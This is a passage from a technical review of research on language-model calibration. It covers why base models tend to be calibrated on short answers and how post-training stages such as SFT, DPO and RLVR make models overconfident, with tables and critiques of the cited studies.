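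Each question had 50 sampled responses. Software extracted the final answer from most of the mathematical ones. A post-trained Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters reduced each of the remaining responses to a short answer, then judged which ones agreed. The error measure was smooth ECE, with the width of the averaging curve fixed at 0.05 so that the results resemble an ordinary ECE with narrow bins.

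The theory predicts calibration for base models that answer directly, and nearly all of those evaluations showed it, even for models with under a billion parameters. It made little difference whether the model answered in a phrase or a sentence, although the examples in the sentence prompts deliberately varied their wording. The errors on OpenMathInstruct-2 for three sizes of Qwen3 show the pattern:

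| Version and style of answer | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base, word or phrase | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Base, full sentence | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| Base, step by step | 0.230 | 0.203 | 0.202 |
| Post-trained, word or phrase | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.951 |
| Post-trained, full sentence | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.504 |
| Post-trained, step by step | 0.099 | 0.126 | 0.154 |

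The low calibration errors in the first two rows are a little less impressive than they look. A model that has to answer a competition problem without working through it is probably wrong most of the time, so to be calibrated it only needs confidence as low as its accuracy. Trivia is a better test of the theory because models can be right at many levels of confidence.

The values near 0.95 are hard to believe as measures of overconfidence. They would mean that the model gave the same answer almost every time and was almost always wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues don't explain them, but they mention that Qwen models often reasoned at length when told to give only the answer. They discarded such responses if the first line was longer than 15 characters, so a short opening line could have passed this filter and counted as the answer.

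### What post-training and reasoning did

Post-trained models were often miscalibrated and usually overconfident. In one family built on Mistral 7B, the version trained with DPO was much worse calibrated than the base model or the version trained only with SFT. That fits the theory, which covers SFT but not DPO.

This is weaker support than the success with base models, because the theory allows a post-trained model to be calibrated but gives no reason to expect it. Most developers also apply several kinds of post-training to a released assistant, so comparing it with its base model cannot show which kind made its calibration worse. In the abstract of their November 2025 preprint, Nakkiran and colleagues attributed the miscalibration to instruction tuning by reinforcement learning, but in the abstract of the version accepted at ICLR 2026, they attribute it to "instruction-tuning procedures"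 in general. Taken literally, the newer wording includes SFT, which the theory gives no reason to blame.

Step-by-step reasoning upset calibration in base models too, but it made them underconfident on mathematics, whereas most post-training makes models overconfident. Suppose 30 of 50 sampled solutions to a word problem reach the right answer and the other 20 scatter over a dozen wrong ones. The semantic confidence is 60%, but the most common answer is right. If most problems look like this, the model's most common answers are right almost 100% of the time at about 60% confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this on GSM8K, where the most common answer was nearly always correct but often had only a weak lead.

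The 60% in this example is a fair estimate of how often a single sampled solution is right. It is too low only for the answer that wins the vote, which is the answer semantic calibration is defined on. A user who takes one response would therefore need a different confidence figure from one who takes a vote over 50 responses from the same model.

A model could lower its loss by moving probability from the stray solutions to those that end in the common answer. In the example, this could reduce the loss by up to 0.51 nats per problem, over twenty times the reduction from correcting 70% to 60%. But the model would have to favour those solutions from their first steps, before it had worked out the answer. Reasoning improves accuracy by letting the model reach an answer that it could not have given at once, and so could not have predicted in advance.

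The same base models were calibrated on the same problems when they answered directly, so mathematics is not the cause. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. At the three Qwen3 sizes in the table, they had smaller calibration errors than the base models that reasoned, so post-training does not always make calibration worse.

### Training a model to predict its own answers

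The most direct test of the theory uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights while the model's original weights stay fixed. Nakkiran and colleagues applied it to base versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on GSM8K. For each question they sampled 50 responses from the model, kept only the final answers, and trained the added weights to produce those answers without any reasoning first, whether or not they were correct.

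The best possible adapter would have a log-loss equal to the entropy of the model's own answers, so any excess loss measures how much the adapter failed to learn. The researchers measured this excess on 2,000 questions held out of the adapter's training and compared it with the original model's calibration error.

Five model sizes and three answer styles gave 15 cases. Where the gap was small, the calibration error was small too. Both were large in the cases with step-by-step reasoning and when the smallest model answered in full sentences. That last case is informative because the model did not reason, so a rule that reasoning harms calibration would not have predicted its large error.

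Still, this evidence covers only one model family and one question set, and most of the pattern comes from the difference between reasoning and direct answers. The two differ in other ways, such as response length. It is also unclear how large an adapter can be, or how long it can be trained, before the task no longer counts as "easy to learn".

### Calibration did not improve with capability

Nakkiran and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error in base models answering directly, using accuracy as a stand-in for scale. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions, including that of Kadavath and colleagues, had found that larger base models were better calibrated. The lack of correlation is consistent with the theory, in which size matters only through the model's ability to predict its own answers.

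Some apparent improvements in calibration with capability follow arithmetically from higher accuracy. A model that puts all its confidence in one answer on every question has a calibration error of one minus its accuracy, so the worst possible overconfidence shrinks as accuracy grows. Among the overconfident post-trained models, the researchers saw little correlation between capability and calibration beyond the effect of this limit. Underconfident models had smaller errors when their accuracy was close to perfect, but the researchers were not sure that this would hold up.

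### Limits of the evidence

Nakkiran and colleagues restrict their claims to confidence measured by sampling and leave open whether stated confidence could become calibrated in a similar way. They used only four question sets, and several steps of their theory lack formal definitions and proofs. A model can stay calibrated on both trivia and arithmetic only if it can tell them apart, which is easy for these sets but may not be easy for a mixture of similar questions.

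The measure takes dozens of responses per confidence figure, and it has a bias that the paper does not discuss. If a model spreads its probability evenly over ten answers, each has 10%, but the most common one in 50 samples will make up about 17% of them on average. This makes a model look more confident than it is on questions where no answer is clearly the most likely. The judge that groups the answers can also change the figure, because splitting one meaning in two lowers the confidence and merging two meanings raises it.

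Later work builds on this idea. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) presents a benchmark for long scientific answers, and *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) uses agreement in meaning between samples as a training signal.

The theory also predicts that calibration should fail when responses are grouped by a property that an adapter cannot learn to predict. The 650 evaluations don't test this, because all of them group responses by meaning. A researcher could test it by regrouping the same responses by something the model probably cannot predict, such as whether the answer has an even number of letters. If calibration held anyway, it would not come from the model's ability to predict its own answers.

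## How well calibrated are base models in practice?

Much of the early evidence that base models are calibrated comes from multiple-choice tests that Kadavath and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2022. Their four base models had 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters and were trained the same way, so they differed mainly in size. The models are now outdated, but the tests showed how much calibration depends on the prompt.

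The questions came from BIG Bench (a large collection of tasks from many contributors), MMLU, TruthfulQA, and two sets that test logic and the reading of long passages. Each prompt labeled the answer options with letters, and the model answered with a letter. In this format, the 52-billion-parameter model's probabilities lay close to the diagonal of the reliability diagram. Calibration improved with model size in almost every case, and it also improved when the prompt included five example questions with answers. Kadavath and colleagues saw no link between accuracy and calibration across the BIG Bench tasks, so the model could be well calibrated on a task it mostly failed.

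Calibration was good even on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, where the theory gives no reason to expect it. Larger models also did no worse than smaller ones in this format. This may be because the prompt shows the true answer next to the misconception, and recognizing the true answer is easier than producing it unaided.

### Formats that spoiled calibration

Calibration was poorer in BIG Bench's own format, which lists the options without letters and makes the model write out its choice in full. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that letters help because each option is then a single token.

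A second change, replacing the last option of each question with "none of the above", did more damage. Most MMLU questions still had one correct answer, but accuracy fell sharply and the probabilities for that option became much less reliable. Even the largest model chose it too rarely, and 20 example questions in the prompt did not remove this bias. To choose "none of the above", the model has to judge whether each answer is correct, rather than only compare the answers with each other.

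They therefore asked for that judgement directly, with a prompt that gave a question and one proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. Half of the proposed answers were correct and half were randomly chosen wrong options. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on these questions, except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident.

### P(True) on the model's own answers

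The same prompt can also give P(True) for an answer the model has just produced. Kadavath and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1 to trivia questions, arithmetic, grade-school maths problems, a missing-word task and Python programming problems.

Without example questions, P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed near 50% for most answers, though it still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Adding 20 examples brought P(True) much closer to the actual share of correct answers but improved the AUROC much less. The examples mainly showed the model which part of the probability scale to use.

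Models were worse at judging their own answers than at judging listed options, probably because any answer a model samples is already plausible to it. Models of every size were better at separating right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. Including five of the model's own samples in the prompt for comparison improved its judgments of short answers, but helped less with code and maths solutions.

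In 2026, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured a small P(True) error for the base Llama 3.1 70B. This result supports only part of the claim above, because they asked the model about listed options, which is the easier version of the task.

### Model size and training time

Pythia is a family of eight base models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on the same text in the same order. Its developers saved copies of each model throughout training, so researchers can track how calibration changes. Zhu, Xu and colleagues measured the ECE of these models on three tasks in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023).

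The first task was the pretraining task of predicting the next token at a random position in a passage. Models of every size had an ECE below 0.1, and the largest was only slightly better calibrated than the smallest. The second task was to predict the first token of a name or other entity in Wikipedia text, which tests factual memory. Larger models were noticeably more accurate and better calibrated on this task.

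The third task was MMLU with five example questions. All eight models were barely more accurate than random guessing, yet ECE fell steadily as model size increased. A model that guesses among four options is calibrated if it gives each of them 25%, and the larger models moved in this direction, with confidence in a lower and narrower range.

Training time had a similar effect. Zhu and colleagues found that the 1.4-billion-parameter model's next-token ECE dropped very early in training and then stayed low, while its accuracy kept rising. On MMLU, accuracy hardly changed, but calibration kept improving until the last checkpoint, where the ECE rose. They suggest overfitting as a possible cause, but a single rise on one task is weak evidence.

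In the same comparison on four other model families, calibration improved steadily with size in Llama 2, OPT and FLAN-T5, and with exceptions in the original LLaMA. FLAN-T5 is not a base model, because Google had already trained it on instructions.

The next-token ECE covers only the model's top guess, so it could miss errors in the rest of the distribution. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes a test of the whole distribution. The test fits a correction that uses only the model's predicted probabilities and measures how much it lowers the log-loss on held-out text. This reduction is a lower bound on the calibration error, so a small reduction is only weak evidence of good calibration. A more flexible correction might have found more error.

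### Why size helps with letters but not with sampled answers

These results seem to conflict with those of Nakkiran and colleagues, who found that answer frequency was about as well calibrated in small base models as in large ones. They note the difference from the multiple-choice studies but do not explain it.

Their theory predicts that a base model will be calibrated if it can predict its own answer before it starts writing and pretraining has removed every easy improvement on that kind of text. One-letter answers always meet the first condition, because the model's first output is already its distribution over the answers. So if small models are still miscalibrated on these answers, the theory implies that pretraining has left some easy improvements unmade.

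That is plausible for exam questions with lettered options, which make up a small share of a corpus and require the unusual skill of working out an answer and then matching it to the right letter. A small model that hasn't learned to do this may put its probability on a letter for irrelevant reasons, such as its position in the list. Direct answers to trivia questions look much more like ordinary text.

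Zhu and colleagues' results fit this account. Model size made little difference to calibration on next-token prediction, the pretraining task, and more difference on the task least like it. In Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, small models also had little room to improve, because their calibration errors were already low with five example questions in the prompt. No study has tested this explanation directly, but a researcher could do so by asking one family of base models the same questions in both formats.

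Work on fine-tuning produced another apparent contradiction. In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned earlier pretrained models on classification tasks. As training went on, the models' confidence kept rising whether their predictions were right or wrong, so they did not become calibrated.

Chen and colleagues' result concerns models after fine-tuning, so it doesn't contradict the calibration of base models. Fine-tuning for classification usually means many passes over a small labelled set, which can lead to the same overconfidence as in image classifiers trained on repeated images. The result does show that starting from a pretrained model doesn't prevent this overconfidence.

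### Example questions can make calibration worse

Kadavath and colleagues found that example questions improved calibration, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues got mixed results in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023). They tested LLaMA base models with up to eight randomly drawn examples in the prompt and repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives the ECE of the 30-billion-parameter model, with its accuracy in brackets.

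| Task | No examples | 1 example | 4 examples | 8 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| News topics (AGNews) | 0.261 (37%) | 0.043 (83%) | 0.049 (82%) | 0.047 (86%) |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 0.083 (61%) | 0.163 (93%) | 0.112 (96%) | 0.080 (96%) |
| Whether one text implies another (RTE) | 0.023 (67%) | 0.051 (74%) | 0.048 (75%) | 0.058 (75%) |
| Common-sense questions, with reasoning | 0.048 (36%) | 0.232 (59%) | 0.283 (64%) | 0.289 (65%) |
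| Science questions (OpenBookQA), with reasoning | 0.036 (39%) | 0.231 (56%) | 0.206 (65%) | 0.191 (66%) |

In Zhang and colleagues' summary, calibration first worsens and then improves as examples are added. Of the tasks in the table, only film reviews follow this pattern closely. One example was enough to correct calibration on news topics, and on the reasoning tasks it never returned to its starting level.

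The film-review figures also show that a high ECE can come mostly from underconfidence. At 93% accuracy, overconfidence can add at most 0.07 to the ECE, so at least 0.09 of the 0.163 must come from underconfidence. A single example was enough to teach the model the task, but the probabilities it gave its answers were too low on average.

Zhang and colleagues found models overconfident when they reasoned before answering, with many wrong answers given at high confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues found base models underconfident when they reasoned through grade-school maths, but the two studies measured confidence differently. Zhang and colleagues used the probability of the answer token after the model had written one chain of reasoning. By then the reasoning has usually settled the answer, so the token gets a high probability even if the reasoning is wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled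 the reasoning 50 times, so disagreement between attempts lowered the confidence.

The variety of the examples in the prompt matters as well as their number. On film reviews, a smaller LLaMA model given eight different examples had an ECE of 0.064. When Zhang and colleagues filled the prompt by repeating a single example, the ECE was 0.111 with one way of repeating it and 0.219 with another.

Scaling by a single temperature did not reliably correct these errors. On one small classification task, the best version of temperature scaling lowered the average ECE of the base Llama 2 7B only from 0.203 to 0.190. A more flexible method, which fits a curve and then averages its output within bins, lowered it to about 0.1. There may be no single temperature that works, because the size and even the direction of the error change with the prompt.

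### Odds stated in the prompt

The tests above compare confidence with accuracy. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick et al., 2024) instead tests whether a model's probabilities match odds stated in the prompt. If someone blindly draws a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red ones, the model should give "red" a probability of just over 50% as the next word. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave "red" 99.7%.

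They wrote roughly 165,000 problems of this kind about colours and 34,000 about other pairs, such as spruce and cedar trees in a storm. Another 4,500 problems asked for a whole number drawn evenly from a short range. They tested eight open models in base and post-trained versions, along with four OpenAI models. They instructed the post-trained models to match the odds, while the base models just continued the sentence.

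Three measurements describe each answer. The first is the total probability on the valid options. The second is the distance between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, which is zero when they match. The third compares entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. An even choice between two options has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits.

The base models' distances on the colour problems, from 0.47 to 0.60, look very poor but are hard to interpret. These models put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the two colours, because a sentence can continue in many other ways, and the missing probability counts as error. If there were 51 marbles of one colour and 98 of the other, a model that put 38% of its probability on the two colours in exactly the right ratio would still have a distance of about 0.46. The base Llama 3.1 8B, which put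 an average of 38% on the two colours, had a distance of 0.55.

The whole-number problems give a cleaner comparison, since base models put 82% to 96% of their probability on valid numbers. The base models' distances were between 0.13 and 0.21, compared with 0.22 to 0.71 for the post-trained versions, and post-training increased the distance for all eight models. On average, base models gave the most likely number 28% of the probability and post-trained models gave it 66%, while the correct share was about 23%.

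Post-training reduced entropy by an average of 0.50 bits on the colour problems, 0.36 on the other pairs and 1.19 on the whole numbers. The post-trained open models had roughly half the entropy needed to match the odds. This agrees with Kadavath and colleagues' brief test of an RLHF-trained model, whose probabilities needed a temperature of 2.5 to look calibrated. A rule that always puts 70% on the larger number did better on the two-option problems than any of the post-trained models, including OpenAI's.

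The base models' entropy was close to the right level, but that doesn't show that they followed the odds, because a model that puts 80% on the wrong colour has the same entropy as one that puts 80% on the right one. Lovering and colleagues also found that base models did worse on the colour problems when one number was much more common in text than the other, which they attribute to word frequency. But smaller numbers tend to be more common, so a large difference in frequency often comes with lopsided odds, and a model that leans towards an even split would do badly on those problems anyway.

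Training on log-loss gives only a weak reason to expect base models to pass this test, because a writer who mentions 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones doesn't pick the drawn marble's color at random and may choose blue to suit the story.

### Calibration over long passages

Calibration can also be lost as a text gets longer. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares the entropy of a model's own writing with its log-loss on human writing, two quantities that should be equal. If the entropy is higher, the model is underconfident and its writing tends towards incoherence, and if it is lower, the writing becomes repetitive.

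In one experiment, base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, read the first 128 tokens of Wikipedia passages, stories and programming solutions, then wrote up to 1,024 more. Their per-token loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of their own text kept climbing, so the gap between the two widened with length.

The cause they propose is that a model in training always continues human text, but when it writes, it continues its own. Sooner or later it draws a rare token that it has seen too seldom to continue well, and the following predictions become more uncertain. In a simplified version of this process, where a token seen only once in training derails the text, the chance of derailing shrinks with the amount of training data m in proportion to

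$$m^{1/\alpha - 1},$$

where α describes how quickly word frequencies fall from common words to rare ones. For prose α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data barely helps. For code it is about 1.5, which makes the exponent −1/3, and ten times the data would cut the risk by about half.

The measured exponents were similar, at around −0.05 for prose and −0.3 for code. At an exponent of −0.10, dividing the error by ten would take ten billion times as much data. Cao and colleagues caution that three datasets are too few to establish the link with word frequencies. Newer model families did somewhat better than older ones, and the researchers suspect this is because the training data changed.

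Short answers largely avoid this problem because the drift has little time to build up. The drift might add to the underconfidence of base models that reason at length, since every extra step is another chance to go wrong, but neither Cao and colleagues nor Nakkiran and colleagues tested that.

The claim that base models are calibrated is therefore safest when the question is of a familiar kind, the answer is short, and the prompt has a clear format and several varied examples. Outside those conditions, prompt and task matter more than scale. Adding one example to the prompt made the same LLaMA model's ECE about five or six times as high on the two reasoning tasks, but cut it by five-sixths on news topics. Scale helps most when the format is unfamiliar to small models, and it hardly reduces the drift in long prose.

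## How much calibration does post-training remove, and at which stage?

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), one for the base model and one for the post-trained model. For a subset of MMLU questions, each plot groups the model's probabilities for options A, B, C and D into bins and shows the share of correct options in each bin. The report describes the base model as highly calibrated and states that post-training "hurts calibration significantly" on the same questions.

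The plots include all four answer options, so an overconfident model departs from the diagonal at both ends. Options it assigns high probability are correct less often than predicted, and options it assigns low probability are correct more often than predicted.

Post-training reduced GPT-4's calibration without reducing its ability. In a separate set of exams, the base and post-trained versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions. Post-training also greatly improved GPT-4's performance on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions.

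OpenAI gave no ECE for either plot and did not say which questions made up the subset or whether it gave both versions the same prompt. It said it fine-tuned GPT-4 with RLHF but withheld the training method and data, citing competition and safety. The plots therefore show calibration before and after a process whose steps outsiders don't know. Outsiders also cannot repeat the test, because OpenAI has not released the base model. The replications use open models, whose developers publish both the base and post-trained versions.

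### Multiple-choice questions, with and without the chat format

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran a close replication on MMLU with six pairs of open models to find out whether the training or the chat template had damaged calibration. The chat template is the fixed layout of markers that separates the user's messages from the assistant's. Developers introduce it during post-training, so a base model and an assistant usually differ in both training and template. To separate the two effects, they tested each post-trained model twice, once with the plain prompt they gave the base model and once in its chat template. Neither prompt contained example questions.

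The first three columns of figures are ECEs. The last is the share of questions that the post-trained model got wrong when prompted with its chat template.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain prompt | Post-trained, chat template | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.27 |
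| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.26 |

On average, post-training raised the ECE by 0.13 and the template raised it by another 0.03, while accuracy rose slightly at both steps. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that post-training is the main cause of the miscalibration and that the template worsens it.

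That is true of the average, but two small models, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, contribute two-thirds of the total increase from training. The template accounts for only 1% of the overall increase in Qwen3 4B, compared with 49% in Llama 3.1 8B and 57% in Llama 3.1 70B. Some of the template's effect may come from the wording of the request, which changed slightly along with the template.

The error rates help to compare models of different sizes, since a model that is certain of every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma's ECE equaled its error rate, and the 27-billion-parameter one's came very close. Both models were almost certain of nearly every answer, so the larger one has a lower ECE mainly because it was wrong less often. The ECEs of the two Qwen models were 80% to 90% of their error rates, and those of the two Llama models were about half. How a developer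 post-trains a model seems to matter more here than the model's size, though three families are too few to be sure. The comparison also assumes that the ECEs cover only each model's chosen answer, as the figures imply.

The test with P(True), written percentages and phrases covered the same six pairs, for 18 comparisons in total. With a plain prompt, post-training raised the ECE in all 18. Adding the template raised it further in 12 and lowered it in the other six. The ECE of Llama 3.1 8B's percentages, for example, rose from 0.35 in the base model to 0.65 after post-training, then fell to 0.51 with the template. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues link the template's effect to models' greater trust in answers presented as their own.

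### Short answers to factual questions

People rarely ask chatbots for one-letter answers. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead tested five pairs of open models on 22,267 questions that call for a short written answer. About 12,500 came from PopQA, whose questions were generated from the Wikidata database of facts, and the rest came from TriviaQA. The models took the most probable token at each step, and software checked their answers against lists of accepted names.

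Their measure of confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's T tokens,

$$\bar{p} = \Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\Bigr)^{1/T}.$$

This is an average per token, not the probability of the whole answer. Suppose a model gives the first token of a five-token name a probability of 80% and the other four almost 100%, since they only complete the name. The whole name has a probability of about 80%, but its average is 95.6%. The measure therefore tends to be higher for longer names.

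Answers with an average of at least 0.95 count as near-certain. The table gives each pair's ECE and the share of near-certain answers that were wrong, calculated from the counts that Huang and colleagues report.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | Near-certain answers wrong, base | Near-certain answers wrong, post-trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 4% | 25% |
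| Qwen3 8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 4% | 23% |

Huang and colleagues stress the number of near-certain errors, which ranged from 38 to 104 in the base models and from 560 to 2,061 in the post-trained ones. Within each pair, the number rose 10-fold to 35-fold. Part of the rise occurs because post-trained models give many more near-certain answers overall. Llama 3.1 8B gave 1,444 before post-training and 5,592 after. The table removes this effect by showing errors as a share of near-certain answers. A calibrated model should be wrong on less than 5% of the answers it gives with confidence above 95%. All five base models met that standard, and none of the post-trained models did.

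Llama 3.1 8B appears in both studies. Post-training raised its ECE by 0.10 on MMLU answer letters and by 0.24 on written answers, so the measured loss of calibration depends heavily on the test.

Two annotators checked 500 of the near-certain errors by hand and confirmed that 98.6% were real factual errors, so grading mistakes do not explain them. The errors were most common on subjects of medium to low popularity, with between 10 and 10,000 Wikipedia views a month. The larger model did not make fewer of these errors. On PopQA, the number rose from 58 before post-training to 680 after it for Qwen3 8B, and from 72 to 812 for Qwen3 14B.

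The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the exact figures, because this is a preprint from September 2026 and its tables give different counts for the same model. The base Llama 3.1 8B makes 38 near-certain errors in the main comparison, 23 in the breakdown by question set and 63 in a comparison of training stages. The post-trained Qwen3 8B makes 1,768 in one table and 924 in another, so post-training multiplied its near-certain errors by 35 or by 10, depending on the table.

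The accuracy results are inconsistent too. Post-training lowers accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points in every pair in the main comparison, but raises it in the breakdown by question set, which covers four of the five pairs. If the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B really fell from 55% to 46%, lower accuracy rather than higher confidence could account for about 0.10 of the 0.24 increase in its ECE. Still, in every table, post-trained models make several times as many near-certain errors as their base models.

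### Does the chat format explain the near-certain errors?

Huang and colleagues also tested the effect of the chat template on three of their model families. They counted near-certain errors for the base model with a short instruction and two worked examples, for the post-trained model in its chat template, and for the post-trained model with a bare prompt.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, chat template | Post-trained, bare prompt |
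| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Even without the template, the post-trained models made between 4 and 14 times as many near-certain errors as the base models. Removing the template left 51% of the increase in these errors for Mistral, 34% for Qwen and only 15% for Llama. Huang and colleagues conclude from the remaining errors that changes to the weights account for most of the overconfidence, but their own counts do not support "most".

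The control is also confounded. Huang and colleagues describe the bare prompt as identical to the one the base models received, but the bare prompt they print contains only the question and "A:", without the base prompt's instruction or examples. Without an instruction to be brief, a post-trained model may answer in a full sentence, which changes what the average over its tokens measures. Some of the drop in near-certain errors could come from the missing instruction and examples rather than the missing template.

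Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used a better design because they gave base and post-trained models the same plain prompt. Both studies found that post-trained models remain worse calibrated outside the chat format. Their results differ on how much the format adds to the miscalibration, possibly because one study had models answer with a single letter, whose length a template cannot change, and the other had them write a name.

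### Supervised fine-tuning on its own

To separate the effects of SFT and RLHF, Zhu and colleagues post-trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA base model themselves, first with SFT for three epochs (passes over the data) and then with RLHF. They measured calibration on the same three tasks as in their Pythia tests.

For SFT, they compared two sets of example responses. Alpaca contains 52,000 instruction-response pairs that an OpenAI model generated from 175 tasks written by people. OpenAssistant contains conversations written by volunteers, from which they took 11,000 single exchanges in English. They cut the two sets to the same size.

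SFT generally made calibration worse, and Alpaca did more harm than OpenAssistant. In almost every run, calibration worsened with each epoch. One exception was on MMLU, where the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after the first epoch, before it deteriorated. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model had become better at following instructions. If so, SFT has two opposing effects on a multiple-choice test, because learning the format improves calibration early on while repeated passes over the data gradually worsen it.

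They attribute the difference between the two sets to how varied the responses are. When they mapped the responses by meaning, Alpaca's fell into dense clusters, while OpenAssistant's were spread more evenly. They admit that this explanation rests mostly on intuition. The sets also differ in who wrote them.

LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, damaged calibration much less than training all the weights did. With LoRA, the ECE often changed by only about 0.001 over the epochs, while full training raised it visibly.

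These results are consistent with the argument from log-loss. SFT minimises log-loss, but only on its example responses, and a model can memorise about 11,000 examples seen three times much more easily than a pretraining corpus. The steady rise with each epoch fits the pattern seen in the image classifiers.

Zhu and colleagues tested the RLHF stage by training a reward model on responses that GPT-4 had ranked, then using proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train a model that had already had three epochs of SFT on Alpaca. The model's ECE did not get significantly worse, even after three epochs of RLHF, and they conclude that RLHF might do no further harm to a model that has already had SFT. But two of their choices could have hidden an effect of RLHF. They ran this stage with LoRA, which had also limited the damage in their SFT runs, and they started from one of their worst-calibrated models.

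### From base model to DPO in the Zephyr lineage

Other researchers study post-training stages using models whose developers published intermediate versions, such as the Zephyr models. Hugging Face built these from Mistral 7B, first with SFT on about 200,000 dialogues and then with DPO.

Nakkiran and colleagues sampled full-sentence answers from this Mistral family and found the base and SFT versions much better calibrated than the DPO version.

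Huang and colleagues applied their per-token measure to closely related versions of the same lineage. At a confidence threshold of 0.95, the base model made 186 confident errors, the SFT version 13 and the DPO version 655. The SFT version's count was low because it answered in sentences of roughly ten tokens, while the base model used about three. The small words in a sentence usually have plausible alternatives, which lower the average probability per token. When Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.80, the SFT version made 1,473 confident errors and the base model 1,341. These similar counts are in keeping with what Nakkiran and colleagues found by sampling.

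The figure for the DPO version is harder to interpret. Its answers averaged 29 tokens when they were right and 41 when they were wrong. A per-token average of 0.95 gives the whole string a probability of 86% if it is three tokens long, but 21% if it is 30. Almost half of the answers also hit the 32-token limit. Raising the limit to 64 only moved the share of near-certain errors from 2.99% to 3.10%, so cutting answers short did not create them. It is still doubtful whether "near-certain" means the same thing for this model as for the other two.

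As a check that does not depend on length, Huang and colleagues measured the entropy of the first token. It fell from 3.15 nats in the base model to 1.98 after SFT and 0.70 after DPO. This check works only if the first token is part of the answer. If a model starts every reply with "The", its first-token entropy is low because its phrasing is fixed, which is little evidence of its confidence in the facts.

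### Four stages of one Llama model

The Tülu 3 models avoid most of these problems. The Allen Institute for AI built them from Llama 3.1 8B and published a checkpoint after each post-training stage (SFT, DPO and RLVR). At every stage, the models answered the factual questions in about three tokens on average, so the per-token measure is comparable across stages.

| Stage | Near-certain and right (share of all questions) | Near-certain and wrong (share of all questions) | Share of near-certain answers that are wrong | First-token entropy (nats) |
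| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 6.5% | 0.28% | 4% | 3.63 |
| SFT | 13.3% | 1.16% | 8% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.79% | 12% | 2.15 |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.83% | 13% | 1.94 |

Every stage made the model more confident in both its right and wrong answers. Either SFT or DPO did the most harm, depending on the measure. SFT produced the largest relative increase in near-certain errors, from 63 to 258, while DPO produced the largest absolute increase, from 258 to 621. RLVR added another 231. The share of near-certain answers that were wrong rose by about four percentage points with SFT, slightly less with DPO, and about two with RLVR.

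Huang and colleagues do not report ECE by stage, so this evidence covers only the most confident answers. A model could have become better calibrated at moderate confidence even as these errors multiplied. First-token entropy does not resolve this, because it should also fall when a model learns to answer more questions correctly. More near-certain answers would be an improvement if nearly all of them were right, but in this lineage they were not.

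Huang and colleagues' explanation for the SFT stage is unconvincing. They argue that log-loss against a single correct token sharpens the model's predictions by penalising it for spreading its probability. But pretraining uses the same loss, also with a single observed token per context, and produces base models that are well calibrated on short answers. The cause must be something else about SFT, such as its data, the number of passes over that data or the style of answer it teaches.

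### What RLVR does without the other stages

The Tülu 3 figures show RLVR only after SFT and DPO have changed the model. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied RLVR directly to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra pretraining on mathematics. They trained it on about 17,000 maths problems using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

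Before training, the model generally gave right responses a higher average log-probability per token than wrong ones. Afterwards, both averages were higher and the gap between them was smaller.

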